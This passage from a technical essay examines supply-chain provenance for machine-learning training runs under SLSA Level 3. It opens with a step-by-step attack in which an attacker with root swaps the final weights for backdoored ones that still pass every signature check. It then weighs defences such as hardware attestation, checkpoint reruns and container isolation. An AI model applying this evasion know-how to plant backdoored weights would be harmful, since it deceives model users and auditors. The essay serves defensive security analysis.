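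2. On day 30, the attacker opens a shell on the node that will save the final weights and downloads the altered weights to it.
3. The training code writes the real weights to storage. The attacker pauses the job before it exits and overwrites them, using the job's own storage credential.
4. The attacker lets the job exit normally. The scheduler withdraws the credential, and the signer hashes the altered files and signs the record.

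| The verifier's check | Result |
|---|---|
| The signature comes from the cluster's signer | Passes |
| The builder ID is on the user's list for Level 3 | Passes |
| The digest matches the downloaded weights | Passes, because the signer hashed the altered files |
| The repository is good/my-model and the branch is main | Passes |
| The container image, arguments and datasets are the expected ones | Passes |
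| There are no unexpected external parameters | Passes, because the platform left out the session |

The attacker never needed the key. The record's only defect is an omission, and every value in it is true, but it still links the good repository to a backdoored model.

An attacker who hid the same backdoor in the repository or a library could get an equally convincing record, but the malicious code would usually be among the inputs an investigator could examine. After the swap, the investigator would find nothing wrong with the code, the container image or the datasets.

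The cluster did not meet Level 3, so this is not strictly a failure of Level 3. But the user could not have learned from the record that the cluster fell short, because the record would look the same if the cluster had banned shells.

### Banning shells on release runs

The most direct remedy is to ban interactive access during runs whose weights the team plans to release. Researchers still need shells for experiments, so the cluster could offer two kinds of job, one with shells and one without. SLSA requires a separate builder ID for each mode of operation with different security properties, and recommends a separate signing identity as well. Users of the weights would then accept only the ID for jobs without shells. Those jobs should also have no outbound internet access, or the training code could connect to an outside machine and take commands from it.

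The drawback is that nobody can repair a run in place. The team has to stop the job, reproduce the fault on other machines, commit a fix and restart from a checkpoint. If the job saves a checkpoint every six hours, a stop at a random moment loses three hours of work on average. On 1,000 accelerators that is 3,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.4% of a 30-day run. Ten such stops would lose about 4%. Faults that appear only at full scale would use more accelerator time, because the team might need the whole cluster to reproduce them.

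### Recording and reviewing sessions

A platform that allows shells has to record them somewhere that root cannot reach, because root can stop or edit any recorder on the node. It could route every connection through a gateway on another machine that stores what the engineer types and sees. Even that transcript may not be enough, because if the engineer runs `python fix.py`, it contains the script's name but not necessarily its contents.

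Giving a verifier something useful to check is also difficult, because verifiers compare external parameters with expected values and nobody can predict what an engineer will type on day 12. SLSA warns that a list of commands is probably impractical to verify even for ordinary builds, because the commands change each time. A verifier could easily check the number of sessions, but the obvious value to require is zero, and for users who require that, recording sessions has the same effect as banning them.

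Fixed operations seem more promising than free-form shells. The control plane could offer a few commands, such as lowering the learning rate, skipping a damaged batch of data or restarting a node, and record each use. SLSA allows verifiers to accept a range of values if every value in the range is safe. A user might therefore accept any reduction in the learning rate, but not a command that replaces files.

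For anything else, a person has to read the transcript. The reviewer could sign a Verification Summary Attestation, a SLSA format in which a trusted party states the result of its checks. Users would check that summary instead of the transcript, which may contain confidential code. Review takes a skilled person's time after every session, and users have to trust that person's judgement. It would probably catch careless mistakes, but an attacker can make harmful commands look like ordinary repairs. Transcripts may be more useful after an incident. In the swap example, the transcript would show a large download shortly before the job ended.

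### Restarting from a signed checkpoint

If an engineer has opened a shell, the team can discard the session's effects. The signer hashes and signs each checkpoint soon after the job writes it, and the storage system then prevents anyone from overwriting it. After the session, the scheduler prepares clean nodes and starts a new job from the last checkpoint signed before the session began. Any fix the engineer found goes into the repository, so the new job's record covers it.

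SLSA has a similar rule for build caches, which also hold intermediate files that later builds use. Either only the control plane may write to the cache, or each entry must have its own Level 3 provenance.

The team loses the work done since that checkpoint and has to store more data. A 30-day run with four checkpoints a day produces 120 checkpoints. If each is 980 GB, keeping them all takes about 118 TB. Hashing them at 2 GB per second takes about 16 hours over the month, on a machine that does no training. Users also have to check a chain of records, one for each restart. Rahman and colleagues describe a summit where practitioners already found it hard to verify large volumes of provenance for ordinary software.

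A signed checkpoint shows which job wrote the file and when, but not that training produced it. If an attacker used an unnoticed shell on day 5, every later checkpoint could contain the effects, and restarting from one would preserve them.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can test whether training produced the weights by rerunning part of it. The auditor starts from a signed checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded data until the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the stored file. In the swap example, rerunning the last six hours would take less than 1% of the original computation and would produce the real weights instead of the backdoored ones.

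An attacker who expected this would tamper earlier, although later training might weaken the backdoor. Suppose the auditor picks 6 of the 120 six-hour segments at random to rerun. If the attacker altered one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking it. If the attacker altered 12, the chance of picking at least one is about 48%. To have a 95% chance of picking the altered segment when there is only one, the auditor would have to rerun 114 of the 120.

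Comparing the results is harder than for most software, because the same training code can produce slightly different weights each time. Computers round the results of additions, so the order matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256 because 257 rounds to 256 both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. Accelerators add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow.

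A team can sometimes get identical weights from a rerun if it plans for this from the start. It has to fix the type and number of chips, the software versions, the random seeds and the order of the data, and use only operations that always add numbers in the same order. Any difference in the weights would then indicate tampering or a fault. Fixed-order operations are often slower, and some operations have no fixed-order version. If the number of nodes changes after a failure, the auditor has to repeat that change too.

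Without identical results, the auditor has to allow a margin. Repeating an honest segment several times shows roughly how much the weights normally vary, and the auditor can investigate anything outside that range. This would probably catch a crude swap, but an attacker could try to keep the backdoor's changes within the margin. Shorter segments give rounding differences less time to grow, so the margin can be narrower, but they require more checkpoints.

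According to Rahman and colleagues, practitioners at the summit also suggested running builds in parallel to detect compromise, but few of their teams could use reproducible builds consistently. SLSA accepts an independent rebuild as one way to meet its requirements, but a partial rerun would not count because it confirms only part of the build. The rerun also would not detect a backdoor in the recorded code or data, because it would reproduce the backdoor.

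An outside auditor would need the code, the dataset and a comparable cluster to rerun the training. Few auditors have such a cluster, and few laboratories would hand over their code and data. A laboratory can do the rerun itself, but if it uses the same cluster with the same people in charge, whoever swapped the weights may be able to interfere with the rerun too.

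## The view that hardware must vouch for the training node

An external signer has no evidence of what happened on the nodes during training. One response is that this evidence has to come from the nodes' hardware, because root controls all the ordinary software on them. Each node's processor would sign a statement of what software the node loaded, using a key that root cannot read.

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, which shields code and memory even from the machine's operating system. Older versions, such as Intel SGX, protect a single process, while newer ones, such as AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*. Both kinds support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the loaded software and another machine checks it.

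### Whom the hardware keeps out

A training platform could use such hardware for three different jobs.

| Job | Whom it guards against | Relevance to Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shield a signer from root on the same machine | The tenant's training code | Protects the signing key |
| Prove what software the node loaded | Anyone who misreports the software | Not required, but supports the record |
| Hide the tenant's code and data from the platform | The platform's operator | None, because Level 3 trusts the operator |

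Most confidential-computing products aim at the last of these. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the goal as letting an operator run a model without being able to read or alter it. Level 3 needs the opposite protection, because it assumes a trusted operator and an untrusted tenant. In a confidential virtual machine, the tenant's root account is inside the protected area. If the signer is in there too, the hardware protects the key from the cloud provider but not from the training code.

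To shield a signer on the node, the operator would have to give it its own protected area, such as an SGX process or a second confidential virtual machine. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) notes that process-level protection requires developers to rewrite parts of their programs, and that attackers can extract secrets from SGX through side channels (indirect signs such as timing). Even perfect shielding would protect only the key. The signer would still have to get the commit and the dataset digests from somewhere, and root could falsify anything that came from the node. The control plane could send these values over an authenticated connection, but then it might as well sign the record itself.

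Some tools put the key within easier reach of the training code. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes and signs models on the GPU, which makes authentication up to 269 times faster than its CPU-based baseline. It copies the private key into GPU memory and assumes the signing machine is secure. That assumption may suit a developer who signs their own models, but on a node where the tenant has root, the training code could probably read the key.

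### A key in a security chip

Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can hold a signing key. As with a hardware security module, root cannot copy the key, but hostile training code may be able to have the chip sign a false record. A password on the key doesn't help much, because some program on the node has to hold the password, and root can read that program's memory. The operator can also tie the key to the node's startup state, so that the chip won't sign if the node boots a different operating system. Hostile code that starts after a normal boot leaves that state unchanged, so the chip will still sign for it.

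A *quote* is harder to fake. The chip has registers that record what the machine loaded, and software cannot simply write a value into them. It can only add a measurement, which the chip combines with the old value:

new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)

During startup, the firmware measures the next program before running it, that program measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The final register values depend on every component measured and on their order. A verifier then sends a random number, and the chip signs the register values and that number with a key it uses only for statements it has generated itself. Root can request this signed statement, called a quote, but cannot remove a startup measurement without restarting the machine. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor or a similar trusted component produces an equivalent report.

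The verifier also has to know which values to expect. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source conference, list what a user of a confidential virtual machine has to trust, including the processor, its microcode, the firmware, the boot loader, the kernel and the programs above it. If nobody else can rebuild this software from source, any of its vendors could supply the expected value for a malicious version, and a matching quote would confirm only that the software came from that vendor.

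### What startup measurements miss

Measurements of a confidential virtual machine usually end at startup. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMD's basic report covers only the virtual firmware. A different boot method adds the kernel, the initial file system and the boot options to the report, but the report still doesn't cover containers, settings and programs loaded later.

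Startup measurements miss most of what matters for training, because the training code usually arrives in a container after the node has started, and an engineer might open a shell days later. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with the command `kubectl exec` and act as root there. The startup measurements would not change. Their remedy is to release decryption keys only to an application whose hash a separate service has checked, and to disable memory dumps in the machine's kernel. This protects the application's secrets but doesn't record what the administrator did.

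Linux can measure some later events with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which logs the hashes of programs, libraries and configuration files as the system opens them. It would normally record that somebody started Python, but not what they typed into it. Galanou and colleagues instead attach small monitoring programs to the kernel and include them in the measured startup image. Each verifier can choose which events to record. One of the paper's two test cases is a build pipeline. But the monitors share a kernel with the code they watch, so an attacker who took over the kernel could probably defeat them.

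Startup measurements could still show whether a cluster allowed shells, which the user in the swapped-checkpoint example could not tell from the platform's own record. If the cluster's nodes started from a published image with no remote-login service, their quotes would differ from those of nodes that had one. Training code with root could install such a service later, so the platform would also have to block outside connections somewhere root could not control, perhaps on a network card that isolates the node from its host.

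### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues deal with the period after startup by placing an observer beside the build. Their prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, and takes its jobs from GitHub Actions.

1. A manager program starts a fresh enclave from a public image, and Amazon's hardware measures the image.
2. Inside the enclave, a program called the Enclave Client starts a sandbox, which is a restricted container.
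3. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports the commit hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts this value only once.
4. The tenant's build starts in the sandbox. From then on, the design treats everything in the sandbox as hostile.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished artifact.
6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the image measurements, the commit hash and the artifact hash together. The manager publishes the result in a public log.

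Hostile build code cannot change the commit hash, because the Enclave Client stored it before the code ran. The code can still report any artifact hash, which SLSA also allows.

The prototype built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. The figures below exclude the time to start each enclave, which averaged 42 seconds. An operator could avoid this wait by keeping some enclaves ready.

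| Build | Sandbox on an ordinary machine | Enclave with a standard sandbox | Enclave with a hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (14% longer) | 2 h 14 min (62% longer) |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

NeoVim built faster in the enclave, probably because the enclave keeps its files in memory. The hardened sandbox intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system, which explains most of its overhead.

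The design does not transfer easily to training. Its sandbox runs the build as an unprivileged user, but training code often has root and direct access to the GPU driver, so it has more ways to attack the observer. The prototype also could not have used a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves have no direct access to other hardware.

Security chips and Intel TDX both have registers that accept new measurements after startup, which may make the sandbox unnecessary. A measured startup program could add the commit, the container digest and the dataset digests to a register before launching the training code. The training code could not remove these measurements, even with root over the whole virtual machine, so every later quote would reflect the real commit. The code could still choose the output digest. It could also request signed reports, which Level 3 arguably forbids even when the code can't falsify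 the important fields.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts attestable builds for companies that keep their code secret. The builder publishes hashes of the source code and build settings, along with a measurement of the result, but keeps the files private. A laboratory could use a similar method to let an outsider confirm that a model came from the code an auditor reviewed.

### Kettle's claim to Level 3

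Arko and Asad (2026) say in *Kettle* that hardware attestation can satisfy Level 3 without a separate signing key. Kettle builds each piece of software in a fresh confidential virtual machine and writes a SLSA v1.2 record there. It then puts a hash of the record in the attestation report, in a field that software in the virtual machine can fill in. The processor signs the whole report with a key that never enters the virtual machine, so Arko and Asad conclude that build steps cannot reach the key.

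They are right about the key, but hostile build code may not need to reach it. Whoever requests a report chooses what goes in that field. If the build code had root in the virtual machine, it could write a record naming good/my-package, hash it and request a report containing the hash. The startup measurements would still match Kettle's, because the genuine Kettle did start. All three of Kettle's verification steps would pass. Level 3 rules out this use of the key.

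Arko and Asad plan to add an inner sandbox like the one in Hugenroth and colleagues' design, and access controls to restrict root, but they have built neither. Their argument for Level 3 also relies on an orchestrator in a separate virtual machine, although elsewhere they describe Kettle assembling the record inside the machine that runs the build. For now, Kettle seems to protect builds well against a hostile host but poorly against hostile build code, the main threat Level 3 addresses.

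### Atlas

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), all of Intel Labs, apply hardware attestation to machine learning. They assume that the company providing the computers, the sites hosting models and the people producing them may each be dishonest, but they trust the hardware, the service that keeps the records and the verifiers who check those records.

Atlas runs the training code in a trusted execution environment and places an attestation client in the training provider's system. The prototype uses Intel TDX and works with Kubeflow, an open-source tool for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. Its client consists of a sidecar, which is a container that runs next to the pipeline and writes the records, and a service that collects attestation evidence from TDX.

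The client records:

- the hash of every dataset, model or other file that goes into or comes out of the pipeline
- changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration during training
- hardware attestation evidence and timestamps
- the hashes of earlier records for the same inputs, so that a user can trace a model back through each stage

The client signs each record with a key generated in the trusted execution environment and sends the signed record to a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log. The records use a format from C2PA, a standard for documenting the origin of photos and videos. When a pipeline takes in a new file, the client also calls a verification service, which compares the file with known good values and checks its history.

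Because the client can follow the weights as they change, it can record more than a scheduler outside the nodes could. But running inside the node also exposes the client to the training code. Spoczynski and colleagues describe no barrier that would stop training code with root from altering the client or using its key. TDX keeps the cloud provider out of the virtual machine, and the sidecar's container separates the client from ordinary training code, but code with root on the virtual machine can get into both containers. Atlas records are therefore more trustworthy when the provider is dishonest than when the tenant is.

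Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on a small scale by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They ran the reranker on Intel Xeon processors, in versions based on the 2-billion-parameter models Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in every test, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching reduced it by up to half. The researchers call the performance results preliminary.

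Atlas does not yet cover the kind of job that trains a large model. Spoczynski and colleagues say that attesting GPUs and other accelerators is difficult, and they leave training across several nodes to future work. Supporting multi-node training would require the trusted execution environments on different nodes to attest to one another, and a way to check the data passed between them.

### What GPU attestation covers now

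A quote from the processor doesn't cover the GPU, which does most of the computation in training. NVIDIA has added attestation to its recent GPUs, and *OTRO* (2026) lists the H100, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 among those that have it. These GPUs also isolate the memory they assign to each virtual machine.

Schambach and colleagues describe the check for GPUs of the H100's generation. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a report containing that number. It signs the report with a key that it created at startup and certified with a permanent key built into the device. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads the expected measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report.

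A match shows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode with the expected firmware and driver. It does not identify the training code, data or model, so evidence about those has to come from the virtual machine.

The protection extends to several GPUs in one server. Asad and Grunseid trained models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, using Intel TDX to protect the virtual machine and encryption to protect the links between GPUs.

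| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

At 13%, a 30-day run would take almost 34 days. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations on each GPU ran at full speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, the company that develops Kettle, so they have an interest in low figures. But the training figures are well above the 1% to 3% they report for well-configured inference (running a finished model). They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds or how long attestation takes. Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs, which engineers would want when a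 training run slows down or fails.

Training on several servers is harder because NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, as large clusters normally allow. The data must instead pass through processor memory on both servers, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 GB per second for each GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests. If an eight-GPU node had to send 140 GB of updates for the 70-billion-parameter good/my-model after each step, moving them out of the GPUs alone would take about 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds if each GPU had a direct 50 GB per second connection.

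TDISP, a new standard, would let a network card and a GPU both join the protected virtual machine, which should remove this detour. It needs hardware and driver support that was not yet shipping on the platform Asad and Grunseid used. They measured only single-server jobs, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a large cluster.

The amount of evidence grows as well. A job on 1,000 GPUs, with eight in each node, would produce 125 processor quotes and 1,000 GPU reports every time it started. The nodes would also have to check one another before exchanging data, because a single unattested node could send altered updates to the rest. And the user would need proof that all the reports came from the same job.

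### Objections to relying on hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the platform with trust in the hardware's manufacturers. For training, that usually means trusting a processor company, a GPU company, their firmware, and the software in the startup image. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by building the same program on hardware from several vendors and checking that the results are identical. A user then needs only one vendor to be honest. For large models, this has the same cost and rounding problems as rerunning the training.

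Security flaws in the hardware also take longer to recover from in training than in software builds. The attestation includes the firmware version, so if somebody later finds a flaw in that version, users can reject everything built on it. Hugenroth and colleagues propose rebuilding the affected software on corrected machines. Rebuilding Clang would take about an hour, but retraining a large model might take another month.

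Researchers published physical attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025, and according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these environments are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access. This limitation matters less for Level 3 than for the environments' usual purpose, because a tenant who runs code on a cluster normally can't touch the machines. It matters a lot when a laboratory trains on its own cluster and wants to convince outsiders who don't trust it, because the laboratory's staff can open the servers.

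The most basic objection is that a program can load correctly and still misbehave. Arko and Asad acknowledge that attestation identifies the source code without showing that it is safe. A training program with the expected hash could contain a bug that lets an outsider take control on day 20, and the startup measurements would not change.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a computation was correct without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. The proof is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on the security of the machine that produced it. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) uses such proofs to show that a particular compiler produced a given program from a particular source file.

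*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof shows that the released weights came from a public starting model through the declared training procedure, using data the developer had committed to in advance. Root access to the training node would not help an attacker forge the proof.

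Generating the proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step, depending partly on how many weights LoRA added. A run of 10,000 steps would take roughly 47 to 87 hours to prove, unless several machines shared the work. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The method replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

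Training a large model from scratch changes all of its weights at every step, so proving it would take far more computation. For small fine-tuning jobs, though, such a proof would expose the checkpoint swap that every check on the cluster's signed record missed, because the altered weights would not match the proof.

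## How far root reaches on an accelerator node

All three views depend on whether someone with root on a training node can use it to reach anything beyond the node. The external-signer design assumes they can't. That assumption is mostly sound if the node is a virtual machine, or a whole server with the right control hardware. It usually fails if the node is a privileged container on a machine that several jobs share.

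A virtual machine for training usually has GPUs *passed through* to it. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, assigns it whole GPUs, and the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the tenant's operating system runs directly on the hardware. Containers on a Kubernetes host are less isolated from each other than virtual machines because they share the host's kernel. Root inside a *privileged* container is effectively root on the host because the container has almost every right that the host's root account has.

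The answers below assume that the signer has its own machine and that the provider has fixed the flaws it knows about.

| Can root reach… | Virtual machine with its own GPUs | Rented bare-metal server | Privileged container on a shared host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signing key? | No | No | Only if the signer ever runs on that host |
| A credential that can request signatures? | Only if the machine's cloud account has that right | Only if the machine's cloud account has that right | Often, because root can use every credential on the host |
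| The data the signer reads? | Its own job's output, and other jobs' files if the storage server is lax | The same, and perhaps other tenants' nodes over the network | The data of every job on the host |
| The next job on the machine? | No, if the provider deletes the machine and resets the GPUs | Yes, if root can rewrite the firmware | Yes, until the operator reinstalls the host |

### The signing key

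To get the signing key, an attacker with root in a virtual machine would have to break out into the host and then break into the signer's machine. An attacker with root on a bare-metal server can read everything in its memory, but an external signer never puts the key there. A privileged container exposes the memory and disks of the whole host, so the operator has to keep the signer off any host that runs training jobs.

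Virtual machines are a strong barrier but not a perfect one. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, demonstrated on live sandboxes at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Each packet a virtual machine sent could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, the length of a common kind of elliptic-curve signing key. Yibelo also took control of a host, but only in a laboratory. Linux's developers have released a fix, and nobody has reported a real attack. The flaw would have put a signer on the same host at risk, even one outside the virtual machine, but not a signer on another machine.

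How far root reaches also depends on how the provider attaches the GPU. Some providers use NVIDIA software on the host to split one GPU among several virtual machines. Cyber Security News reports a flaw in that software, CVE-2025-33220, which let a hostile virtual machine compromise the hypervisor. Passing a whole GPU through to one virtual machine avoids that software, but the provider must still turn on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. Otherwise, root in the virtual machine could use the GPU to read the host's memory.

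Researchers have also gained root on a host by causing errors in the GPU's memory, despite the card's error correction (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). The RTX A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with a different type, HBM, so the result doesn't show that those GPUs are vulnerable.

### Credentials that can request signatures

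Most clouds run a *metadata service*, a local web address where software can fetch facts about its machine and a short-lived credential for the machine's cloud account. Firewall rules can block ordinary containers from reaching it, but root on the machine can usually remove those rules. It is safer to assume that training code has the credential and to limit what the account can do. A training node's account needs to read the job's inputs and write to one output directory. It should not have permission to call the signer or the key management service.

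That is enough for a virtual machine or a bare-metal server if nothing but the tenant's own job runs on it. A Kubernetes host has more credentials because it runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts containers and has a certificate for contacting the cluster's control plane. With standard restrictions in place, the kubelet can read only the secrets of containers on its own host. Root can therefore use the kubelet's certificate to get the secrets of neighbouring containers, but not a key that Kubernetes stores for a signer on another host.

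Monitoring and networking agents can undo this protection. Clusters often run them on every host, and some can read secrets across the whole cluster. Root on any host can then read those secrets too, and might obtain the signing key if Tekton Chains stores it as a Kubernetes secret. The operator should restrict the agents' accounts and keep the key outside Kubernetes. Running the signer in a separate cluster would be better still.

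Workload-identity agents create a similar risk. SPIRE's agent, for example, checks attributes of a process, such as its user account or container, and gives it a matching signed identity. Root can start a process with the right attributes, or read the agent's memory, and so obtain any identity meant for that host. SPIRE's server limits the damage by giving each agent only the identities that an administrator has registered for its host. So for hosts that run training code, the administrator must never register an identity that the signer or scheduler trusts.

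An attacker may not need a credential for the signer if the signer relies on what the host reports. Tekton normally passes a task's results through the container status that the kubelet sends to Kubernetes. An attacker with root on a shared host could falsify the results of another tenant's task on that host, and Tekton Chains would sign them. The operator can prevent this by giving each job its own hosts.

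### The data the signer reads

Root can always change its own job's output until the scheduler withdraws access, and Level 3 allows that. But root might also overwrite another job's weights before the signer hashes them, which would give the attacker a forged record.

Many clusters keep datasets and checkpoints on a file system that every node mounts. In the simplest configuration of NFS, a common protocol for this, the file server accepts whatever user ID the node sends, so root can send anyone's ID and open that person's files. An option called root squashing blocks root's own ID, but root can get around it by switching to another user's account first.

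The file server therefore has to enforce the limits itself. It can let each node mount only its own job's directories, or require a separate cryptographic credential for each user. It also has to make datasets and signed checkpoints read-only, because root can reverse a read-only setting made on the node.

Strict storage permissions don't protect jobs on a shared host with privileged containers. Such a container can mount the host's disks and read or alter every other job's files there, including local copies of datasets. It can also change another job's weights in memory before that job saves them. The operator can forbid privileged containers, reserve whole hosts for single jobs, or run each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine.

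The nodes of a large job also exchange data over a high-speed network, where one node's network card can directly read or write agreed parts of another node's memory. If two tenants share this network, root on one tenant's node might be able to send traffic to the other's. Providers can divide the network into partitions, but these give little protection if root controls the equipment that enforces them. With virtual machines, the host usually keeps control of the network card and gives the tenant a virtual share of it. On bare metal, root may control the whole card, so either the switches must enforce the partitions or the card must reject management commands from the server.

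### The next job on the machine

Deleting a virtual machine removes whatever root installed in it. The provider also has to reset the GPUs to clear their memory, and relies on them to reject firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Deleting a privileged container is much less effective, because root may have installed a program on the host. That program could still be there when the next job runs, as the poisoned cache was when TanStack's release ran. The operator has to reinstall the host, or replace it if it is itself a virtual machine.

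The platform should delete locally cached datasets between jobs or check their digests again, even when no job had root on the host.

### Containers without special privileges

An operator can refuse privileged containers and still let training code run as root inside an ordinary one. NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes lets such containers use GPUs. But they share the host's kernel and GPU driver, and they depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the toolkit that let a hostile container reach the host.

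| Flaw | Disclosed | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely | Access to the host's files |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Access to the host's files |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Root on the host |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Code execution and higher privileges |

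According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the 2024 flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration but not CDI, a newer way of attaching devices. iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete and that NVIDIA finished it with Wiz, the security company that found the flaw.

Wiz also found the July 2025 flaw, and explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could use it to gain full root access to its host. The Hacker News (2025) called it a severe threat to managed AI cloud services, where customers supply their own containers. Wiz had already used other container escapes to reach customer data at two cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

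Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records a severity of 8.5 out of 10 for the 2026 flaw, which also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, the software that manages GPUs on Kubernetes, up to version 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no acceptable workaround, so operators have to install the update. A provider can fix each of these flaws by updating quickly, but four in under two years is a poor record for something that may be the only barrier between tenants.

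The GPU driver is another possible route. On a container host, it runs in the kernel that all the containers share, and ordinary programs constantly send it complicated data. LevelBlue, a security company, points out that a failure to check this data exposes the host's kernel directly. With whole-GPU passthrough, the driver runs in the tenant's own virtual machine, so the same mistake would normally expose only the tenant's kernel.

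NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the company later found malicious code on some hypervisors but did not explain how the attacker reached them. Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) dates the first attempt to 29 November. NVIDIA had published five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), but nobody has said whether the attacker used any of them.

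The breach shows that attackers are interested in GPU hosts and that at least one reached the hypervisor layer by some route, but it doesn't prove that root in a container reached the host through the driver. For a provenance platform, the safest response is to give each tenant a separate virtual machine and run the tenant's containers inside it. An attacker who escapes from a container then reaches a machine that holds only that tenant's work.

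### Firmware that survives a wipe

Reinstalling a bare-metal server replaces its operating system but not necessarily its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and runs its components. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. A tenant who altered the BMC's firmware could leave a backdoor that is still there when the next tenant uses the server.

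Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes a test on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. Eclypsium's researchers rented a server, made a small change to its BMC firmware and returned it. They then rented more servers until they got the same one back. IBM had neither detected nor replaced the modified firmware, according to TechBeacon's *Public cloud bare-metal*.

IBM responded by reinstalling the factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer. It also erased the BMC's logs and changed its passwords. IBM found no sign that anyone had used the weakness maliciously. *'Cloudborne'* (Sheridan, 2019) reports Eclypsium's warning that other providers might be exposed, but Eclypsium tested only IBM, and its test is little evidence of what any provider does in 2026.

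To make bare-metal clouds safer for tenants, Mosayyebzadeh, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) built Bolted, a prototype that used specialised firmware to let cautious tenants place less trust in the provider. The provider is trusted at Level 3, but a provenance platform also needs assurance that a server's previous user left nothing behind.

Reinstalling firmware between jobs works only if the provider can do it through a path that any altered firmware doesn't control. The reinstall also has to cover every component that can store code, including the motherboard, network cards and disks. Preventing root from writing firmware at all is simpler.

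### Control hardware that root cannot manage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can give customers root on bare-metal servers because its own controls run on separate hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards with their own processors and firmware that handle all of a server's network and storage connections. One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane, and it authenticates and logs every management request.

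The Nitro Security Chip, also on the motherboard, prevents the main processors from updating firmware when a customer has the whole server. Whenever the server restarts, the chip also keeps those processors stopped until the Controller has verified the firmware. The Controller manages the motherboard through a private connection to the BMC, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. A customer with root on the server therefore shouldn't be able to do what Eclypsium did.

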